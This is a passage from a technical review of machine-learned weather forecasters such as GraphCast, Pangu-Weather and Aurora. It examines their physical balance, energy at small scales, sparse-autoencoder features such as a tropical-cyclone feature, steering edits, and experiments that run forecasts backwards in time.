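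The paper's other test measured how much the wind energy at each scale had changed since the start of the forecast. The Earth's rotation and the layering of the air make large-scale flow nearly two-dimensional, and in such a flow energy tends to pass from small eddies to large ones. After four and a half days, ECMWF's ensemble and NeuralGCM had both lost energy at small scales, though NeuralGCM had lost less at the very smallest. In FourCastNet 3 the small-scale change fluctuated around zero, while AIFS and GenCast had gained energy there. *Good Forecast, Missing Physics* reports a similar result for GenCast at 300 hectopascals, the level of the jet stream, where energy at the smallest scales drifted upward instead of falling.

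The first account attributes the normal loss of energy to its movement to larger scales, while the second attributes it to dissipation. We can't tell which is right from a change in the energy at one scale, because that change is the net result of everything that adds or removes energy there. The build-up in GenCast and AIFS is therefore better established than the claim that they fail to pass energy to larger scales. Both networks draw random numbers independently at each point, and the researchers think this may be the source of the extra energy.

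The four-network study used a single starting date, 26 June 2021. Selz and Craig used the same date, which they chose because of strong thunderstorm activity over North America. Their forecasts cover the whole globe, including the southern winter, but one date is not enough to tell how much the results vary.

### One corrected variable

The two main balances link temperature to wind, because temperature helps determine the heights of the pressure surfaces, and the slopes of those surfaces largely determine the wind. *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* tests whether neural networks reproduce this link. The researchers let each network run freely for 30 days, by which time its forecast no longer resembled the actual weather. For the next 30 days, they replaced only its temperatures with the true ones every six hours. In a physical model, the heights should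 improve, and then the winds.

These are the changes in error at the 500 hectopascal level, compared with a run that received no corrections:

| | Height, at four latitudes from 2°N to 60°N | East-west wind at 2°N |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 66–82% smaller | 52% smaller |
| Prithvi WxC (IBM and NASA) | 41–68% smaller | 31% smaller |
| FourCastNet 2 | 19–40% smaller | 6% smaller |
| GraphCast | 5% smaller at 40°N, 35–162% larger at the others | 8.5% larger |

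Some improvement is possible even if a network hasn't learned the chain. After 30 days, a free-running forecast is effectively a weather map for some other day. If its winds vary as much as real ones, with standard deviation σ, its typical error is √(σ² + σ²), or 1.41σ. Forecasting the average wind every day would give a typical error of σ, which is 29% smaller. A network could therefore cut its error by up to 29% just by moving its winds toward the average. Aurora's 52% improvement near the equator is well above that, but Prithvi's 31% is only slightly above it. This weakens the paper's claim that both networks confirm the 1969 prediction about the tropics.

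Larger improvements show that a network connects the variables, but it could do this without calculating one from the other as the equations do, because temperature and wind vary together in ERA5. A statistical formula fitted to estimate the wind map from the temperature map would also produce better winds when given the true temperatures.

GraphCast's result is the most surprising because its ordinary forecasts are so good. When the researchers corrected the winds, its temperature errors fell by 69% at 40°N and 61% at 60°N but rose by 41% at 2°N. When they corrected the temperature at all 37 levels, the forecast became unstable, and winds high above the South Pole reached nearly 1,900 m/s, several times the speed of sound. The table shows the results with the top 11 levels left uncorrected, which prevented this instability.

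GraphCast's training data contains nothing like true temperatures combined with the wrong winds. The model may have failed because it never learned how temperature and wind are connected, or because it learned a connection that works only when the inputs already nearly agree. Either way, researchers who study its internals would have to explain how it relates temperature to wind well enough to predict where the relation breaks down.

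The researchers ran each experiment once, from one date in February 2023. They planned to insert data from a different reanalysis to test whether the networks respond to the correction itself or to its resemblance to their training data, but the paper doesn't report the outcome.

### Ordinary forecasts after ten days

A learned forecaster also reaches unfamiliar states on its own. By the tenth day of a forecast, a network with six-hour steps has taken its own output as input about forty times, and any departures from real weather have had time to build up. *PhysMetrics.Weather* (Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues, 2026) checked ten-day forecasts from every day of 2020 for conservation, balance and loss of detail. It scored each model by its difference from ERA5, because real air is never in perfect balance.

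The networks did not conserve mass exactly, but the errors were small. GraphCast lost about 0.003% of its dry air a day, or roughly 0.3 hectopascals of surface pressure over ten days. Relative to ERA5, it gained 0.18% more water a day, while Pangu-Weather lost 0.27%. ECMWF's physics-based model lost 0.10%, and its total energy drifted more than GraphCast's. Conservation over ten days therefore doesn't clearly distinguish physics-based models from networks.

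Balance between winds and heights varied more from model to model. After ten days, the typical gap between the wind and its geostrophic value exceeded ERA5's by 0.2 m/s in ECMWF's model, about 2 m/s in Pangu-Weather and GraphCast, and 29 m/s in FuXi. FuXi was one of the two best networks in Biegert and colleagues' test on extremes, so its forecasts can contain useful information even when their winds and heights disagree badly. Part of the 29 m/s may be noise, because FuXi's forecasts contain too much fine-scale energy, and calculating the geostrophic wind from the slope of the height field magnifies small irregularities. A height error of 10 m between points 100 km apart adds a false wind of about 10 m/s.

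The networks came closer to hydrostatic balance than ERA5 itself, increasingly so as the forecast went on. Kasteleyn and colleagues attribute this to smoothing, which removes the small irregularities that keep ERA5 slightly out of balance, so the result isn't necessarily evidence of more realistic physics. GraphCast's loss of detail fits this explanation. After 12 hours it kept at least half of ERA5's wind energy at wavelengths of 320 km and longer, but after ten days only at 1,127 km and longer.

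Storms provide a harder check. *Evaluating the skill of AI and physics-based models* compares forecasts of the storms that hit the UK in February 2020. GraphCast and Pangu-Weather predicted surface winds at least as well as the average of ECMWF's ensemble. But their errors in physically linked variables were less closely related than the physics-based model's. For instance, if a forecast makes a storm too shallow, with its central pressure too high, its winds should also be too weak. If the wind error doesn't match the pressure error, the network may be predicting pressure and wind more or less separately.

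Rice University's *AI weather models show promise for hurricane forecasts* describes a study of two AI models whose hurricanes often looked convincing but departed from gradient wind balance, especially near the centre. Both models also tended to make the inner core too large, more so in stronger storms. This error could come from the training data, since ERA5 is too coarse to resolve the core.

### Separating learned dynamics from interpolation

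These results differ mainly by scale. The networks usually reproduce the large, nearly balanced motions of the middle latitudes, including how a disturbance travels and which conditions strengthen a storm. *Assessing the physical realism* (Karmouche, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026) also found that AI forecasts perform well in stable large-scale situations, where physics-based models have long-standing biases. But the networks do not reproduce the rapid growth of small errors, and several mishandle energy at small scales. GraphCast's trouble near the equator also fits this pattern, because geostrophic balance constrains the winds little there.

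There is now strong evidence against the claim that a network solves the full equations of motion, thunderstorms included. The successes are weaker evidence about how the networks produce their forecasts. In the case of the hollow without wind, Pangu-Weather may do something like calculating the slope, accelerating the air and turning it. But it could instead have learned the typical response to a small imbalance and scaled it up, since real weather is always slightly out of balance and ERA5 therefore contains many faint versions of the same adjustment. Both methods would produce an inward wind that turns to the right.

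Researchers could try to tell them apart by varying the hollow. For a single layer of air that starts at rest, theory gives the depth that remains once the wind has adjusted:

final depth = initial depth / (1 + (2πR/λ)²)

Here λ is the wavelength of the disturbance, and R is a distance that increases towards the equator and also depends on the depth of the layer of air involved. If R is 1,000 km, a disturbance with a wavelength of 12,000 km should keep 78% of its depth, and one of 3,000 km only 19%. A network that had learned the dynamics should follow the theory at all widths, depths and latitudes, while one that had learned typical responses should do worse at those that are uncommon in ERA5. The real atmosphere has many layers, so finding the exact answer would require running a physics-based model from the same starting states, a comparison that Hakim and Masanam left for later work.

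A stricter test would control what the network sees in training. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, 2025) reports that a network trained without Category 3 to 5 storms could not forecast Category 5 ones, although the approach showed promise in applying what was learned from strong storms in one region to another. The result does not show whether the network failed because it had no general rule or because its training data had too little detail to reveal one.

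Researchers could use simulated weather to rule out the second explanation. They would train one network on all the output of a physics-based simulator and another on the same output without a certain kind of situation, such as disturbances below a certain width. Both networks would then forecast the omitted situations. If only the first network matched the simulator, the full data contained enough to learn from, and the second network had been interpolating. If both matched it, the second network must have learned a rule that holds beyond its examples, whatever steps it uses to apply that rule.

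## Whether features found inside the networks pass independent checks

Pangu-Weather's winds turned correctly around an artificial hollow, but nobody knows what inside the network made them turn. Testing forecasts can't show this, so several groups have examined the networks' activations. The claim they have examined most closely is that GraphCast has a feature for tropical cyclones. MacMillan and Ouellette found this feature after the eighth of the network's 16 rounds of message passing. They ran GraphCast on 40 years of ERA5, collected 2.39 billion sets of 512 activations, and trained a sparse autoencoder to reconstruct each set from at most 32 of 4,096 features. One of these, feature 3243, was active around tropical cyclones in all the major ocean basins.

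### How well the feature finds cyclones

To score the feature, MacMillan and Ouellette compared it with crowdsourced maps of the cyclones of 2019 to 2021. They used the F1 score, which ignores the huge number of nodes where there is no cyclone and the feature is rightly silent:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

A perfect feature scores 1. Feature 3243 scored 0.48, and the best of GraphCast's 512 individual activations scored 0.01.

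Only about 4 of the 40,962 nodes lie inside a cyclone at a typical moment. If the feature has as many false alarms as misses, a score of 0.48 means that it is active at about two of those four nodes and at about two nodes outside any cyclone. But a feature that was active at all four and at nine others would get about the same score. Those nine false alarms would be less serious than the score suggests, because MacMillan and Ouellette counted a node as outside a cyclone if the marked area only partly covered it. A feature slightly wider than the markings would therefore produce false alarms around the edge of every storm. Their maps of Hurricane Ida and Typhoon Hagibis, where the activity follows each storm closely, are compatible with this explanation.

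The score of 0.01 is so low that an activation that found all four nodes would need about 800 false alarms to match it. No single activation identifies cyclones, but the comparison probably exaggerates what the autoencoder adds. The probe is fitted with cyclone nodes given as much total weight as all other nodes, so it accepts hundreds of false alarms to catch a few more cyclone nodes. This badly lowers the score of an ordinary activation, which has some value everywhere, but a sparse feature is exactly zero at most nodes. A stronger baseline would be a probe that used all 512 activations together, or a simple threshold on the surface pressure in ERA5.

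The advantage over single activations was also much smaller for other kinds of weather. For atmospheric rivers, the best single activation scored 0.30, which beat one of the autoencoders and came close to the rest. For blocking, in which a stationary area of high pressure holds up the usual eastward movement of weather, no feature scored above 0.1. Blocking may be an unfair test, because meteorologists recognise it partly by how long it lasts and GraphCast receives only two snapshots six hours apart.

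### Random weights and fresh autoencoders

A feature could reflect patterns in the weather data rather than anything GraphCast learned. To check this, MacMillan and Ouellette trained another autoencoder on a GraphCast with random weights. Many of its features also rose and fell with the day and the year, so daily and seasonal features are poor evidence of learning. Apart from these, the random network's most active features mainly marked fixed regions of the globe, while the trained network's looked much more like weather. This comparison was made by eye, and scoring the random network's features on the cyclone maps would make it more precise.

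The two sea-ice features need a test of this kind too. GraphCast receives air temperature near the surface but no sea-ice data. In winter, the air over ice is much colder than over open water, so a feature that responded to very cold air at high latitudes might follow the ice edge quite well. Nobody has yet reported changing either feature to see whether the forecast responds as it should to more or less ice.

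The autoencoder is another possible source of error because its training starts from random values, and a different start can produce different features from the same activations. In *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, researchers at Tsinghua University and University College London trained five autoencoders at the eighth round, using MacMillan and Ouellette's settings and changing only the random start. They compared the features with the best tracks of 205 cyclones from 2018 and 2019 rather than with markings on weather maps.

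All five autoencoders had features that followed cyclones. The best feature in each scored between 0.345 and 0.512, so the original finding replicates. The scores aren't strictly comparable with the earlier 0.48, because the Tsinghua group took the median over 2,115 moments and counted a node as inside the cyclone if it lay within the radius of gale-force winds. A storm whose gales extend 200 km from its centre covers about ten nodes, which makes a larger target.

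What did not replicate is the idea of a single cyclone feature. In one autoencoder the best feature was far ahead of the second, at 0.512 against 0.203. In another the gap was only 0.027, and calling either of the top two "the" cyclone feature would be arbitrary. The group measured how widely a relation was spread with an effective number of features:

N = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …)

Each p is one feature's share of the total score. N is 4 if four features contribute equally and 1 if a single feature contributes everything. Even in the autoencoder where one feature led most clearly, N was 18.5 for the position of cyclones and 59.5 for the pattern of pressure around them. The overlap between the two relations was more concentrated, with an N of 4.4.

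The information about cyclones is in GraphCast, but its division into numbered features depends partly on the autoencoder. The same paper cites evidence that features which change from one training run to the next can still lie within the same small set of directions. If that holds here, it would be more accurate to say that GraphCast represents cyclones in a certain subspace of its 512 dimensions, and that feature 3243 is one convenient direction within it. Comparing the directions of features across the five autoencoders would test this, but the group did not do so.

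The best feature also detects some cyclones much more reliably than others. For Hurricane Dorian in 2019, it was weak and patchy while the storm was developing. Its score reached 0.846 near Dorian's peak, then fell as the storm decayed, so "well-organised cyclone" might be a better label for the feature than "cyclone".

### Strengthening Hurricane Ida

None of this shows that GraphCast uses the feature, so MacMillan and Ouellette tested that by editing the feature in a ten-day forecast of Hurricane Ida. The forecast started from the weather at 12:00 UTC on 28 August 2021, when the storm was beginning to intensify rapidly. They multiplied the coefficient of feature 3243 by 1 + γ at every node after the eighth round of message passing, and repeated this edit at each of the forecast's 40 steps. They ran the forecast with γ at −0.5, −0.1, −0.05, 0, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5.

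Higher values of γ gave Ida stronger winds and a lower central pressure, and negative values gave a weaker storm than the unedited forecast. At every value but the highest, Ida kept roughly to its path and died out over land as it should. At the highest, 0.5, the storm kept growing until it was physically impossible.

The runaway happens because the edit adds an amount proportional to the feature's own activity, so a storm that is stronger after one step probably gets a larger increase at the next. If each increase carried over in full, 5% per step would multiply the activity by seven over 40 steps, and 50% per step would multiply it by about ten million. The smaller edits produced realistic storms, so GraphCast evidently damps most of the extra strength between one edit and the next.

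MacMillan and Ouellette then checked whether the edited storms were physically possible. Mass conservation and hydrostatic balance largely held, apart from the extreme setting. Gradient wind balance is a more specific test. Take a wind of 50 m/s at 50 km from the centre of a storm at 26° latitude, and suppose that an edit raises it by 10%. The force that the slope has to supply, per kilogram of air, is:

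before: 50²/50,000 + 0.000064 × 50 = 0.053 m/s²

after: 55²/50,000 + 0.000064 × 55 = 0.064 m/s²

The slope must therefore steepen by about 20%, from 5.4 to 6.5 metres per kilometre. GraphCast's grid is too coarse for such an intense core, but the same rule applies to its weaker storms. MacMillan and Ouellette calculated the wind expected from each forecast's pressure field and compared it with the forecast wind around the eye. The two agreed closely at the intermediate settings.

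MacMillan and Ouellette acknowledge that the later rounds may have repaired the edit, so the result does not establish that feature 3243 stands for a whole hurricane, with wind and pressure together. Training fitted those rounds to nearly balanced weather, so they might turn almost any push towards a stronger storm into a balanced one. Similarly, in language models, later layers often compensate when researchers disable an earlier part.

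Evidence from unedited forecasts makes repair plausible. Beylich and colleagues decoded GraphCast's internal state after every round and measured how far the winds departed from geostrophic balance. Weather patterns more than about 1,000 km across, measured as half a wavelength, were close to balance from the start. For smaller patterns, which include hurricanes, the imbalance shrank by about 30% over the rounds. Later rounds therefore seem to make small-scale winds and pressures more consistent with each other even when nothing has been edited. However, geostrophic balance is not the right standard close to a hurricane's centre.

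Researchers might settle the matter by combining the two methods, editing feature 3243 at the eighth round and decoding the state before the ninth. If the stronger wind already came with a steeper pressure surface, that would suggest the feature carries both. If the two only matched after the sixteenth round, the later rounds must have corrected the mismatch. Because the decoder could also affect the result, the same test would be needed on random directions for comparison.

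Multiplying a coefficient also can't create a storm, only strengthen or weaken one, because the feature stays at zero wherever it was zero before. Adding the feature's direction to the activations over a calm patch of warm ocean would be a harder test. If a cyclone with the right circulation formed there, the feature would be doing more than strengthening a storm that other activations already represent.

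### Edits with controls

MacMillan and Ouellette compared their edited forecasts of Ida with an unedited one. Gu and Last added stronger controls, but they tested two related features from the same autoencoder instead of feature 3243. One tends to be active in deep convection and the other where air near the surface spins strongly. In seven rapidly intensifying cyclones, Gu and Last reduced each feature to its normal storm-free level and measured how much less the central pressure fell.

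The median loss of deepening was 2.5 hectopascals for the convection feature and 3.0 for the vorticity feature. Unrelated features that are active about as often made a difference of less than 0.1 hectopascals. This is good evidence that GraphCast uses something in those two directions, but the effect is small for storms whose real central pressures fell by tens of hectopascals. If several features carry overlapping information about a cyclone, as the Tsinghua results suggest, GraphCast could lose one and still forecast most of the storm.

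Amplifying the features gave larger but less convincing results. Amplifying the convection feature reduced the error in central pressure by a median of 51% with the best strength for each storm, which nobody could have known in advance. When Gu and Last chose the strength for each storm using the other six storms, the median error was 7.4 hectopascals, worse than the unedited forecast's 6.4. In the same test, amplifying the vorticity feature reduced the median error to 2.5 hectopascals.

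Even the vorticity result is weak evidence of where GraphCast goes wrong. All seven storms intensified rapidly, and GraphCast tends to make such storms too weak, so any change that deepens them is likely to help. A standard statistical correction, which adds the average error of the other six storms to the forecast, did slightly better than the vorticity feature, with a median error of 2.3. It seems safer to say that amplifying specific features can offset the intensity error, whatever its cause, than to argue, as Gu and Last do, that it locates the error in those features.

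To confirm that one feature in GraphCast follows the model's mesh and not the weather, the researchers shifted the input weather east or west by a fixed angle, such as 90 degrees. A feature that tracked storms would have moved with them, but this one stayed at the same mesh nodes. Removing it raised the global error in two-day forecasts of the height of the 500 hectopascal surface by 1.5 m, or 19%. Removing a feature that covers a similar area but follows the land had almost no effect.

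The mesh feature therefore passes a test of whether the network uses it, but it has no physical meaning to check. The two edits covered matching areas but may have disturbed the network by different amounts, which could explain part of the difference. Many other mesh features mattered less. Gu and Last suggest that such features might help carry local signals around the globe. But in a preliminary test, removing one of them hardly changed the effect of amplifying the vorticity feature, which doesn't support the idea.

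### Aurora's encoder and the seasons

Studies of Aurora are mostly about what its activations represent, and their evidence is weaker. Richards and Balan trained linear classifiers on the encoder's output and recovered the boundary between land and sea with 99.9% accuracy. Aurora receives that boundary as an input, so the results for heat and instability are more interesting.

For heat in Europe, the classifier found 95% of cases above the 75th percentile of temperature but only 80% of those above the 99th. Its overall accuracy rose from 96% to 99% between the two thresholds, because rare events hardly affect accuracy. Richards and Balan conclude that the encoder represents the rarest extremes less well, but the classifier may instead have had too few extreme cases to learn from.

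The instability score looks impressive, with 92% of the most unstable cases found. Richards and Balan measured instability with the K-index:

K = (T₈₅₀ − T₅₀₀) + D₈₅₀ − (T₇₀₀ − D₇₀₀)

T is temperature, D is the dew point (the temperature at which the air's moisture would start to condense), and the subscripts are pressure levels in hectopascals. Aurora doesn't receive K, but K is calculated by adding and subtracting quantities that depend on Aurora's inputs. An encoder that preserved temperature and humidity would make K fairly easy for a linear classifier to find, even if the encoder didn't represent instability itself.

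All these data come from ten time steps over less than three days in July 2024. Weather changes little in six hours, and neighbouring places have similar weather, so the millions of values contain only a few independent situations. A classifier could score well by learning which parts of the map were hot or unstable that week. Testing it on another season would be a simple way to check for this.

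Kasteleyn and Lucic examined activations inside a small version of Aurora and found no separate cluster for storms. They summarised the activations over the whole United States. Across the days of 2005, the largest pattern of variation in these summaries followed the season and accounted for 24% of the variance. They also compared 17 stormy and 30 calm days from that year's hurricane season, and the two groups overlapped. A storm that fills a small part of the map barely changes such a summary, even if the activations at its centre identify it perfectly, so the lack of a storm cluster need not conflict with the cyclone feature in GraphCast.

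They also applied a method called layer-wise relevance propagation to a forecast of the Great Storm of 1987, which struck northwestern Europe. The method works backwards through a network and assigns each input a share of the credit for the result. Most of the credit went to the storm's centre and fronts. Masking the 1% of inputs with the most credit changed the forecast pressure over Europe 3.3 times as much as masking a random 1%, measured by squared difference.

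That is evidence that the forecast depends on those inputs, but the control is weak because Kasteleyn and Lucic drew the random inputs from a region that stretches across the North Atlantic. Many of those inputs would have little influence on Europe in a short forecast. Masking a compact patch near the storm but outside its fronts would test whether the fronts themselves matter. The study also measured how much the forecast changed, not whether it became less accurate.

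### A heatwave feature in SONNY

In a standard sparse autoencoder, each feature is zero up to a threshold and then increases linearly. *Beyond Linear Superposition* tests KAN-SAE, a design in which each feature learns its own response curve, on SONNY, a small transformer-based forecaster. It reports that 975 of KAN-SAE's 1,024 features were in use, compared with 566 for a standard autoencoder. The two counts use different definitions, since a standard feature counted if it was ever active, while a KAN-SAE feature counted if the numbers that define its curve were large enough. The standard autoencoder also reproduced slightly more of the variation in SONNY's activations, 86.6% against 84.2%.

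The main example is a feature from the autoencoder with learned curves that was most active on 27 June 2019, at the height of a record European heatwave. Its activity peaked within 2 degrees of the heatwave's centre, while the best match in the standard autoencoder peaked 51 degrees away, over the Middle East. For Typhoon Mangkhut in 2018, both autoencoders had a feature within 3 degrees of the storm. Learned curves may therefore help with some kinds of weather but make little difference for others.

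A match with one event is weak evidence, especially when there are many features to choose from. With 975 features and 51 test days, an average of 19 features would peak on each day. The location makes a coincidence less likely, but one heatwave can't show whether the feature would detect the next one.

The paper also tests whether SONNY uses the heatwave feature in its forecasts. It adds the feature's direction to SONNY's activations in increasing amounts and makes a 24-hour forecast for each of five days of the heatwave. The largest addition raised forecast temperatures by an average of 1.42 degrees across Europe and by more than 3 degrees in parts of France and the Iberian Peninsula. It also raised the forecast height of pressure surfaces in the upper air, which fits the high-pressure system behind a heatwave.

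The warming was almost perfectly proportional to the size of the push, and the paper presents this as evidence that the feature encodes a continuous scale of heatwave intensity. But the edit is applied at the last full-width block, shortly before the output, where a small push in almost any direction might have a proportional effect. The paper reports no comparison with random directions. Its abstract also claims that steering confirmed the typhoon feature, but the paper gives steering results only for the heatwave feature.

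### A fluid model with fewer excuses

When a feature in a learned forecaster doesn't match known physics, the error may be in the physics rather than the feature. The ERA5 reanalysis only approximates clouds and contains other errors. Fewer such errors can explain a mismatch in a network trained on simulated fluids, because a program with known equations generated the flow.

Rosenfeld and Sonnewald, in *Sparse Probes, Murky Physics*, examined a network of this kind called Walrus, which the research group Polymathic built to imitate many fluids and other continuous materials. They trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer and got more than 20,000 features. They used enstrophy, a measure of the total squared vorticity in a flow, to choose which features to examine, then followed those features through several versions of shear flow, in which neighbouring layers of fluid slide past each other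 at different speeds.

Some features played similar roles in several versions, but only intermittently, and they did not correspond neatly to the standard ways physicists break down such a flow. Walrus also made consistent errors in some conditions, spreading structures out too much or concentrating them too tightly. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald linked parts of these errors to changes in which features were active.

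This result is the hardest to reconcile with the expectation that known equations will make a network readable, because shear flow is far simpler than weather and its physics is not in doubt. Still, the result doesn't prove that Walrus computes the flow in an unfamiliar way. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald warn that the mismatch could come from studying a single layer or from the autoencoder. The Tsinghua results show that the autoencoder is a serious concern, since features can change when only its random starting numbers differ.

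### From features to an algorithm

These findings support very different kinds of claim:

| Finding | Does the network represent it? | Does the forecast use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclones in GraphCast (MacMillan and Ouellette) | Yes, and it replicates, but across several features | Probably; editing one feature changes Ida's strength |
| Convection and vorticity in GraphCast (Gu and Last) | By statistical association | Yes, compared with unrelated features |
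| Mesh feature in GraphCast (Gu and Last) | No known physical quantity | Yes, for global height forecasts |
| Sea ice in GraphCast (MacMillan and Ouellette) | Correlation only | Untested |
| Heat and instability in Aurora (Richards and Balan) | Readable in three days of data | Untested |
| Heatwaves in SONNY (*Beyond Linear Superposition*) | One event | Suggestive, without a random control |
| Shear flow in Walrus (Rosenfeld and Sonnewald) | No clean match with standard physics | Some features linked to errors |

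The table has no column for algorithms because none of these studies describes the steps by which a network predicts tomorrow's storm from today's. Craig and colleagues' particle hypothesis proposes a general form for the computation, but not its steps.

Beylich and colleagues come closest to describing the process as a whole. They found that much of the forecast exists before the first round of message passing. When they skipped all 16 of GraphCast's rounds and decoded the encoder's output, the squared error for most variables was 30 to 70% of the error from assuming that the weather would stay the same. The predicted pattern of six-hour change in the height of the 500 hectopascal surface had a correlation of 0.82 with the pattern in the full forecast. In Aurora and ArchesWeather, the correlation was 0.61.

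At that stage the nodes have not exchanged any information, so it is surprising that they can predict the movement of waves thousands of kilometres long. Beylich and colleagues point out that each node has data on two successive states and some of its surroundings, along with its position and the time. This could be enough to estimate which way a wave is moving and extrapolate its movement a little. Part of the skill may also come from the method, because they trained the linear adjustment applied before decoding to match the network's final state, and that adjustment could do some simple forecasting by itself.

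Later rounds make smaller, more local changes. In one example, the early rounds of GraphCast changed the height of the 500 hectopascal surface by up to about 30 m, and the late ones by about 4 m. The Tsinghua group found a related shift in its cyclone features. It compared each round's best feature with the storm's position at the input time and six hours later. Through the seventh round, the features matched the input-time position at least as well as the later one, and from the eighth onward they matched the later position better. A storm moving at 5 m/s travels 108 km in six hours, about the distance between neighbouring nodes, so the cyclone appears to move about one node as the network computes.

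This gives any proposed algorithm something definite to reproduce, but it doesn't explain what moves the storm. Beylich and colleagues say their method does not connect the changing state to the network's learned parameters. The Tsinghua group likewise stresses that its features establish "correspondence rather than use". It also fitted the autoencoders for each round separately, so it could not follow one feature into the next round.

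Tempest and colleagues built a tool to help find candidates for such links. It lets a user select a region on a weather map and see which combinations of GraphCast's activations vary most there. Around a trough of low pressure over North America, the combination that varied most was negative to the west and positive to the east, and similar pairs appeared around other troughs. The researchers hypothesize that GraphCast represents waves this way. The pattern may instead represent the forecast itself, because the activations came from the last round, just before GraphCast outputs the change in the weather, and when a trough moves east the pressure surfaces fall on one side of it and rise on the other.

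*Beyond Linear Superposition* claims to have found a circuit, meaning a chain of features that affect one another. It identifies two features in an early layer of SONNY whose activity over 500 days has correlations of 0.90 and −0.90 with that of the heatwave feature. One supposedly excites the heatwave feature and the other inhibits it. But the 500 days come from two full years, and the first feature is active over most of Eurasia. If one feature is more active in summer and the other in winter, both correlations could be strong without either feature affecting the heatwave feature. Switching off the early features and checking whether the heatwave feature changes would test the claim, but the paper does not report doing this.

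Gu and Last linked features by intervention, but only indirectly. When they doubled a group of vorticity features during a forecast of Ida, the cyclone feature was 65% more active after two days. Doubling a group of convection features made it about 40% more active. Both groups belong to the same round as the cyclone feature, so they can't affect it within a single pass through the network. Their influence has to travel through the forecast weather, where a stronger storm makes the cyclone feature more active at the next step.

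A real link would connect one round to the next within a single pass. It would also have to include the edges of the mesh, which carry messages between nodes and which the autoencoders leave out. The mesh has eight times as many edges as nodes, and storing the edges' activations takes about ten times as much space. For a moving storm, most of the computation may well happen in the messages between nodes.

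Some of this is possible now, because the Tsinghua group has published the autoencoders it trained at all 16 rounds. Someone could weaken the features that follow vorticity at the seventh round, check whether the cyclone features at the eighth weaken too, and compare the result with the effect of weakening unrelated features.

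## Where the skill beyond physics-based models comes from

If researchers traced a chain of features from one round of GraphCast to the next, they could use the equations of motion to check any link that does something a physics-based model also does, such as matching a wind to the slope of a pressure surface. But the main reason to interpret a learned forecaster is its excess skill, the amount by which it beats the best physics-based model on a stated measure. Whatever produces the excess skill is missing from the physics-based model or wrong in it, so researchers can't use that model to confirm it.

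For example, a researcher might claim that a group of features estimates how much the thunderstorms over a patch of ocean heat the air. ECMWF's model has a formula for the same heating. If the two agree, the claim looks stronger, but that estimate can't explain why the network forecasts better than ECMWF's model. If they disagree, the researcher may have misread the features, or the network's estimate may be better than the formula's. Conservation laws still apply, but they rule out few of the possible estimates.

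This is the hardest problem for the idea that weather is a good test of interpretability. To address it, researchers need to know why the networks forecast better than physics-based models. One recent explanation is that the networks forecast well because of what their training data leave out.

### Forecasts run backwards

In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict yesterday's weather from today's. They kept the design, data and training method of an ordinary forecaster and swapped only the inputs and outputs. On ERA5 data, the ordinary network was skilful up to 9.1 days into the future, and the reversed one up to 6.5 days into the past. They counted a forecast as skilful while the correlation between predicted and actual departures from normal in the height of the 500 hectopascal pressure surface stayed above 0.6.

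Predicting the past like this should be practically impossible. If a metal bar has alternating warm and cool patches, the pattern fades as heat flows between them, and it fades four times as fast if the patches are half as wide. If the wide pattern fades to a tenth of its strength in an hour, the narrow one fades to a ten-thousandth. A program that ran this backwards would have to multiply the narrow pattern by ten thousand every hour, along with any rounding error of the same width. Errors in even finer patterns would grow faster still and swamp the calculation almost at once. Friction and mixing smooth out patterns in the atmosphere in a similar way.

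The training data sample the weather only once a day on a one-degree grid. This coarse-graining removes most of the small, fast motions that fade quickest, and what remains is much closer to reversible. The past is still harder to predict than the future, most of all in the tropics, where condensation and mixing are strongest. Forecasts there stayed skilful 1.53 times as long as backcasts, compared with 1.35 times in the northern mid-latitudes and 1.39 times in the southern. The gap was larger still for networks trained on PlaSim, a simple climate model that takes in no observations, so correcting ERA5 towards observations isn't the cause.

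A network can be trained on the same data to predict the weather forwards or backwards in time. The full equations of the atmosphere can't be run backwards for long, so the network learns a rule for a smoother, simplified atmosphere instead. This affects what an interpretation should look for. Hassanzadeh and colleagues compare this kind of learning to learning a video, which plays just as easily in reverse. They don't think the networks learn weather only in this way, because other studies show that they have learned some atmospheric dynamics.

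### Eight slow variables and 256 fast ones

To control how much the data leave out, the group turned to the two-scale Lorenz 96 system, a toy atmosphere with known equations. It has eight slow variables, X, arranged in a ring, and each is coupled to 32 fast variables, Y. With the group's settings, the equation for a slow variable is

dXᵢ/dt = Xᵢ₋₁(Xᵢ₊₁ − Xᵢ₋₂) − Xᵢ + 20 − (Yᵢ,₁ + Yᵢ,₂ + … + Yᵢ,₃₂)

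The first term lets neighbours influence each other, the second is friction, and the 20 is a steady push. The sum at the end represents the clouds. One unit of time corresponds to about five days of weather.

The experiment used 12 networks of the same design, six trained to run forwards in time and six backwards. Half saw only the slow variables and half saw all the variables, with time steps equivalent to about 36 minutes, 3 hours or 6 hours. The forward network that saw only the slow variables every six hours behaved like a real learned forecaster, in that it forecast well, its backward counterpart worked, and it showed no butterfly effect. The forward network that saw all the variables every 36 minutes had realistically fast error growth, and its backward counterpart blew up, as it should, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

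The exponents in the paper imply that a tiny error in the slow variables doubles in about 4 hours in the true system, 3 hours in the network trained on complete data, and 30 hours in the network trained on slow variables at six-hour steps. The group's explanation is that a network trained on coarse data learns the average effect of the small scales on the large ones, without the rapid error growth that comes from representing the small scales individually.

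The sevenfold loss may have another cause, though. The paper also gives the error in the slow variables after a single step:

| Length of step | Network sees slow variables only | Network sees all variables | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 minutes | 0.0056 | 0.038 | 6.8 |
| 3 hours | 0.026 | 0.16 | 6.2 |
| 6 hours | 0.048 | 0.29 | 6.0 |

The networks with complete data were already six to seven times worse after one step. A tiny error has little time to grow in 36 minutes, so the first row mostly reflects how well each network learned its task. The networks with complete data had to predict 264 numbers, while the others had to predict only 8. Training minimised the average error over all the numbers, so the slow variables had only 3% of the weight when there were 264. If the larger task were retrained with more weight on the slow variables and the forecasts were still much worse, fast error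 growth would be the more likely cause.

### Pangu-Weather with shorter steps

Pangu-Weather's separate networks for different step lengths allow a similar experiment on real weather. Its developers meant the short-step networks to fill in the hours between longer steps, but Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran each network on its own. The 24-hour network was skilful for 9.3 days and the 1-hour network for only 2.0 days. Small differences between forecasts grew faster as the step got shorter, and in the 1-hour network they grew almost as fast as in the physics-based model ICON.

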